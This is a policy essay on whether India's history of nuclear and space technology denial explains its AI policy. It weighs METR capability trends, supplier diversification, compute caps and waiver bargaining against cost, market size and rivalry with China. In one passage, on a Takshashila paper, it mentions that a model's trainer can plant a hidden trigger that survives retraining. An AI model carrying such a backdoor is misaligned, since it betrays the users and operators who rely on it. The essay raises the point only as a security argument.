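So the leading model could handle tasks about a hundred times as long. The best public models in METR's tests reached about 27 hours, and a hundredth of that is about 16 minutes. With a six-month delay, the gap is only about threefold, which is one reason access to recent open models matters so much.

The hundredfold figure is sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Even a 10 per cent change would put the two-year gap anywhere from about 70-fold to 170-fold. The pace has also picked up. METR's measure rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours some 20 months later, or a doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the two-year gap would be about fiftyfold.

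A model's ability to complete longer tasks in a test also doesn't translate directly into useful work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the two companies saw in their own work. If the error were the same for old and new models, the ratio between them would be unchanged, but Naam finds that the error is growing, so the practical gap after two years is probably well below a hundredfold.

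The calculation also assumes the two-year delay, without showing that India is two years behind or that a cut-off would put it there. And a country that reaches each level two years after the leader still improves at the same pace.

Whether technology that arrives late is good enough depends on its use. ISRO's engine was still useful when it finally flew because launching a two-tonne satellite was no harder than before. Many AI services are similar. A model that answers farmers' questions in Marathi well enough remains useful even if California has a better one. Cybersecurity is different, because an Indian bank with a two-year-old model may have to defend itself against attackers with a new one.

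## How much of New Delhi's AI policy does this history explain?

India's history of technology denial helps explain why it wants assured access to AI and some models of its own, but it explains much less about why India spends so little or how it chooses which countries to work with. Commentators often cite the nuclear and space disputes when they discuss AI, though they disagree about the lessons. Officials tend to base their arguments on more recent events.

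### Build at home

The most direct lesson is that a country should make for itself whatever a foreign government might withhold. Three days after the Fable 5 order, Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasted the views of two Indian technologists. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, had wanted India to become the world's "use-case capital" for AI, mostly by finding good uses for models made elsewhere. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam had warned of "technological colonisation". The magazine thought the order strengthened Raghavan's case. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reported a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, about 24 times the average annual budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

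That July, Carnegie Endowment (2026) criticised the government's strategy of buying computing power abroad, running models largely trained elsewhere and adding Indian applications on top. The strategy assumed that foreign supply would always be available, an assumption "so comfortable it has rarely been interrogated". If the memory of Tarapur had shaped India's AI policy, planners should have been especially unlikely to assume that supply would continue.

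Kapoor and Zutshi, of the Institute for Competitiveness in India, cite the nuclear programme as proof that India has coped with denial before, but they don't think the experience transfers to AI. They argue that nuclear capability depends on physical plants and has thresholds that a country can reach, while the AI frontier keeps moving. They are right, because a reactor that India finished in 1981 could still produce electricity decades later, but a model that was competitive in 2026 may need replacing within a year.

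They therefore want institutions that can keep producing new models, and conditions for "ten Sarvams" instead of one national champion. Their example is Singapore, which built biomedical research institutes before it had much of an industry. Singapore recruited scientists from abroad to run them, so even their version of building at home relies on foreign expertise.

### Raja Mohan's case against a "third way"

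C. Raja Mohan, a foreign policy scholar and columnist for *The Indian Express*, puts more of the blame on India. In a December 2023 column, he argued that India had campaigned for nuclear disarmament while keeping its own option to build a bomb, and had suffered badly for this "too-clever-by-half posture". He also thought India had neglected American offers of help, and repeated a former foreign secretary's story that President Kennedy had offered, in a handwritten note, to help India build a nuclear weapon before China did. On AI, he warned against seeking a "third way" in technology or claiming that India was exceptional. He called for closer work with the United States and a larger role for private companies.

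In *The Bhabha Blueprint*, written for the week of the Delhi summit, Raja Mohan (2026) draws on an earlier and happier period. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who founded India's nuclear programme, presided over a UN conference in Geneva and argued that developing countries should have access to nuclear energy. He was also getting help from the United States, Canada, Britain and France to build India's programme. Raja Mohan concludes that only countries with their own capability can do much to shape international rules. In his account, India misread nuclear politics after Bhabha's death in 1966 and was isolated within a decade, while South Korea, which started later, now exports reactors.

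The comparison with South Korea leaves out that access to technology depended on joining the NPT. South Korea joined in 1975, but India refused, partly because it had a nuclear-armed China on its border. Some of what Raja Mohan calls posturing was this refusal. He is more convincing about the 24 years between India's first nuclear test and its second round of tests, when it suffered the penalties of being a nuclear power without openly having the weapons.

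His advice would probably help India get American technology, but it offers less protection against losing it later. The June 2026 order made no exception for Britain or Japan, which have much closer ties to the United States than India does.

Future officials study his argument too. Vajiram and Ravi's *Why India Cannot Afford to Repeat Its Nuclear Weapons Mistakes with AI* (2023) and Vision IAS's *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* (2026), both from companies that coach candidates for India's civil service exams, summarise the two columns. Candidates learn that India's own misjudgements contributed to its isolation, alongside the more familiar story of foreign refusals.

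### Buy from several suppliers

A 2025 essay in India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, also drew on the denial regimes but recommended "collaboration over autarky". It argued that Washington could not be India's only technology partner, and that India should build its basic strengths with foreign help "while it still can". India's record supports this, since ISRO learned from France and the Soviet Union, and C-DAC built its computers around imported processors.

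Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* gives the most detailed version. It calls India a "consumer-integrator", meaning it buys chips and models from others and earns money by fitting them into services. Such a country is better off when suppliers compete. The paper therefore advises India not to endorse American efforts to hold back Chinese AI, because India would be left with a single supplier if they succeeded. It also recommends that India resist any coalition that restricts openly published models.

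For chips, the paper recommends public money for software that lets the same program run on different manufacturers' processors. Indian engineers mostly use Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. This makes their skills easy to sell abroad but leaves Indian AI dependent on Nvidia. Such software would cost far less than a chip factory.

The paper rules out chips from China's Huawei on security grounds. It would also keep Chinese models out of defence and intelligence, because someone who controls a model's training can plant a hidden trigger that survives later retraining. In those fields, India would adapt reliable open models on computers it controls. Outside them, the paper calls complete AI sovereignty "neither achievable nor desirable".

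This is the most practical of the Indian proposals, but it works better for models than for chips. An Indian company can switch from an American model to a Chinese or Indian one. Among chips, nearly all the alternatives to Nvidia's, apart from Huawei's, are also American, so if the company won't buy from Huawei, portable software would not protect it from an American export ban.

Official policy is closest to this view. In June 2026, the IT ministry's S. Krishnan said that countries should not be "over-dependent on any one geography" (Patel, 2026, *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*). He was speaking around a summit meant to reduce dependence on China, but the principle applies equally to the United States.

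### Write the rules with other developing countries

In 2025, Waslekar's *India's AI Gambit* proposed that India lead developing countries in drafting an "AI of Humanity Agreement". Its main provision would limit the training of any model to 10^28 arithmetic operations, initially for ten years. The agreement would also create an international AI laboratory and training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa.

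Waslekar, who heads a Mumbai think tank, calls this an "inverse" Non-Proliferation Treaty. His limit would restrain the companies in front and leave everyone else room to catch up. He is right that it would not trouble India soon. Suppose that all 38,000 GPUs in the IndiaAI programme were H100s and trained a single model at 40 per cent of their top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second:

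10^28 ÷ (38,000 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 660 million seconds, or about 21 years

Developing countries have no means of imposing the limit, which would mainly bind American and Chinese companies. Waslekar hopes that both governments would welcome a check on powerful corporations, but in Delhi the following February, the White House's Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. A fixed limit would also loosen over time, because better training methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing.

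Officials have made a milder claim to leadership, in which India sets an example and no one else has to accept a limit. In October 2025, foreign minister S. Jaishankar said India "bears a special responsibility" because many developing countries look to its digital systems for inspiration, according to Outlook Business' *Global South Looks Upto India and its Role in Global AI Landscape*.

### Could India negotiate another 2008 waiver?

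In 2008 India got an exception to the nuclear rules by offering responsible conduct and by being useful to Washington as a counterweight to China. India would need something to offer in return for a similar bargain over AI.

ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, advises India to use its large market in negotiations. Kapoor and Zutshi describe India as Anthropic's second-largest customer base. But India accounted for only 5.8 per cent of the use of Anthropic's Claude.ai service in 2025, so the company could probably survive without it. India also has about 20 per cent of the world's chip designers, Krishnan said in January 2026, as reported by ANI. Many of them work in the Indian offices of foreign companies, so the government would hurt its own engineers if it tried to use them as leverage. India can offer sites for data centres too, though Takshashila Institution points to electricity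 shortages and the extra cooling that a hot climate requires.

Letting outsiders check where India's AI chips are and who is using them would be the closest equivalent to opening reactors to inspectors. It would be India's most valuable offer, because it would address the American fear that chips will leak to Russia or China. It would also be politically difficult, and perhaps the hardest offer to make, because of memories of technology denial and of the years India spent in the 1980s and early 1990s resisting American staff in its computer rooms.

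Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) title a chapter in a Carnegie collection on the Delhi summit "Strategic Leverage Over Sovereignty Moonshots?", but the two are harder to separate than that suggests. India had leverage over nuclear suppliers partly because it had already built reactors and weapons that they wanted to bring under some control. By contrast, no government is worried enough about Indian AI to offer India concessions in exchange for restraint.

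The nuclear suppliers also had an existing rule from which they could exempt India. As of December 2026, India generally needs no American licence for AI chips, and no standing rule bars it from American models. India wants a promise that the United States will not impose such a rule later, which is harder to obtain than an exemption because few governments like to limit their successors.

Even if Washington made an exception for India, the exception would probably be easier to withdraw than the waiver:

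| Question | 2008 nuclear waiver | American licence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it? | 45 governments, by consensus | One government |
| Who can withdraw it? | The group, again by consensus | The same government, at short notice |
| What if the United States stops supplying? | Other members may still sell | No other country can supply the same American model |
| Can the buyer build a reserve? | Yes, of uranium | Of chips, but not of access to a closed model |

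The consensus rule made the waiver hard to win but now protects it, because a friendly member such as France or Russia could block an attempt to cancel it. A US Commerce Department licence has no such protection, and Krishnan's spoken assurance is weaker still.

India could ask for more than it has, such as a written agreement that promises notice before service is withdrawn, or continued service for banks and hospitals that already use a model. It could even ask for a copy of the model's weights to be kept in a secure Indian data centre, though Washington would resist this for fear of theft. But India had a written agreement for fuel at the Tarapur nuclear plant, and it failed when American law changed. France then supplied the fuel, which suggests that a second supplier would protect India better than a more carefully drafted agreement.

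### Who brings up the history?

*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* reports that when Krishnan asked Washington for reliable access in June 2026, he argued that India could not depend on a technology that might suddenly disappear. Any large customer could have made the same argument. He did not mention Tarapur or the Cray in the reported remarks, though he had an obvious opportunity to.

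V. K. Saraswat's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) doesn't mention India's experience of denial. This omission is more surprising, because he once headed India's defence research organisation, whose missile work the supplier countries tried to obstruct. By 2026 he was a member of the policy think tank NITI Aayog. He recommends "selective autonomy", meaning that India should build its own capability in the most important fields while working with foreign partners. He warns against relying on foreign algorithms for border control, satellite images or battlefield decisions.

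IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw also cited a different precedent when he announced plans for an Indian foundation model in January 2025. He compared it with India's Moon mission, which had cost a fraction of what richer countries spent, according to Outlook Business. Cointelegraph's *India to launch generative AI model in 2025 amid DeepSeek frenzy* reported that he was not worried about American controls on Nvidia's chips. The Diffusion Rule was about two weeks old, so this would have been a natural time to complain of a new denial regime.

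Other officials cited newer grievances. In 2026 Jaishankar complained that countries had observed trade rules "selectively" and used their market shares "for non-economic purposes", according to AI Spectrum India. *When AI Ambitions Meet the Geopolitics of Compute*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that a senior state official mentioned the war between Russia and Ukraine during a discussion of sovereign AI at the Delhi summit.

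These examples weaken the idea that India defends its AI policy mainly by citing this history, though they don't prove that officials have forgotten it. Officials asking Washington for technology have good reason not to raise old complaints, and Manmohan Singh was happy to speak of the "technology denial regime" in 2008, when he could announce its end. Appeals to the history come mostly from commentators, who are free to say what diplomats won't. Commentators may also see a connection that matters less to the people making the decisions.

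Asia Research Institute's *A new 'coalition of the unwilling'* gives history a larger role, arguing that past American pressure, including the use of agricultural aid as leverage, goes "a long way to explain" India's caution about the military side of the Quad, its partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. That may be true of defence, but in AI India joined an American-led group within three months of its launch.

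### Countries without this history

Countries that had never been denied technology mostly reacted as India did, which suggests that India's past was not the main cause of its reaction. When the Diffusion Rule put several members of the European Union in the second tier in January 2025, the European Commission protested at once and argued that its members were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Portugal was one of those members, and it had no history of disputes like India's over Tarapur and cryogenic engines. The comparison is imperfect because some other second-tier countries had been refused technology before. Poland had faced the Western embargo as a Soviet ally, and Israel had failed to get a Cray supercomputer for the Technion.

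Many governments already wanted sovereign AI before the June cut-off. Brookings reported that Kratsios built his pitch at the Delhi summit around this wish. He called strategic autonomy "a necessity for independent nations" and then offered American technology as the way to achieve it. He would hardly have done this if only India had been interested. After the cut-off, Malaysia and Belize complained at the UN, in much the same terms as India, about depending on others' technology.

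A country doesn't need a history of denial to object to a low ranking or to want its own models. The history could still have made India react more strongly, but there is little evidence that it did. Indian politicians and business leaders were angry in June 2026, while their government asked for an assurance, ordered a review and kept seeking access to Mythos. When CERT-In finally got access, it tested the model in an isolated environment with limited data, according to Free Press Journal, but a European agency might have done the same.

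### What India has chosen to do

| Choice | Does it fit a history of denial? | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Washington not to cut off access | Yes | Any large user would want this after June 2026 |
| Paying for Indian models | Yes | India's languages and a large home market |
| Subsidising chip plants | Partly | Jobs and a share of a growing industry |
| Joining Pax Silica | No | Rivalry with China, and access to American technology |
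| Welcoming American data centres | No | Foreign companies bear the cost |
| Spending about $1.3 billion over five years on the IndiaAI Mission | No | Limited public money |
| Avoiding Huawei's AI chips | No | Rivalry with China |

India's AI spending is the hardest part of its policy to reconcile with a fear of denial. The IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget is less than a tenth of what Google plans to invest in its data-centre hub at Visakhapatnam. India is counting on private money for the rest. In February 2026, PIB reported that Vaishnaw hoped more than $200 billion would flow into Indian AI within two years. The government has clarified the tax treatment of overseas companies and eased investment rules for data centres, according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*. If the government mainly feared an American cut-off, it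 would have been warier of relying on American companies for so much of the country's computing.

In January 2026, Vaishnaw discussed India's plan for a "sovereign" GPU with Nvidia, an American company, according to Outlook Business' *Vaishnaw Discusses Manufacturing of Sovereign, High-End GPUs in India With Nvidia Officials*. An Nvidia design would presumably come under American export law, so it would not protect India from the government most likely to deny it chips. Someone who believes that history drives the policy could still compare the plan with the 1991 engine contract, in which India tried to learn from a foreign supplier before making its own engines.

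### Market size, cost and China

Cost explains the modest budget and the welcome for foreign investors better than history does. It also helps explain why the government talks so much about using AI in farming, health and education, where India can benefit without paying to train the largest models. Krishnan has promoted Indian computing mainly on price, about $0.65 per GPU-hour compared with $2.50 to $3 elsewhere, according to Outlook Business. A low price matters more if the aim is to get more people to use AI than if it is to keep chips in reserve for an embargo.

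Market size accounts for much of the interest in Indian models. Foreign developers may neglect smaller Indian languages, and a company that serves their speakers well has hundreds of millions of potential customers. In *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*, an interview by Choudhury and Tripathi for Outlook Business, Krishnan called the IndiaAI Mission a "catalyst" and said that an Indian foundation model had to compete globally to succeed. That is a commercial test, whereas a model kept as insurance against a cut-off would only need to be good enough for India to manage without the foreign one.

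Rivalry with China best explains India's choice of partners. India has excluded Huawei from its 5G networks and its AI plans, and it joined a group meant to build supply chains without China. A country that simply wanted as many suppliers as possible would have kept Chinese hardware as an option, especially since the United States had refused India technology more often than China had.

None of these three explanations fully accounts for India's wish to have a fallback against the United States, a friendly supplier whose technology is usually better and often cheaper than anything India could build. The history probably helps explain that wish. It gave India institutions such as C-DAC and made it easy for Indians to believe that a friendly government could cut off supply. Since June 2026, though, they have had a much more recent example. If India now creates something like the proposed 500-billion-rupee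 fund, the 19 days without Fable 5 will be a more obvious cause than the events of 1974.
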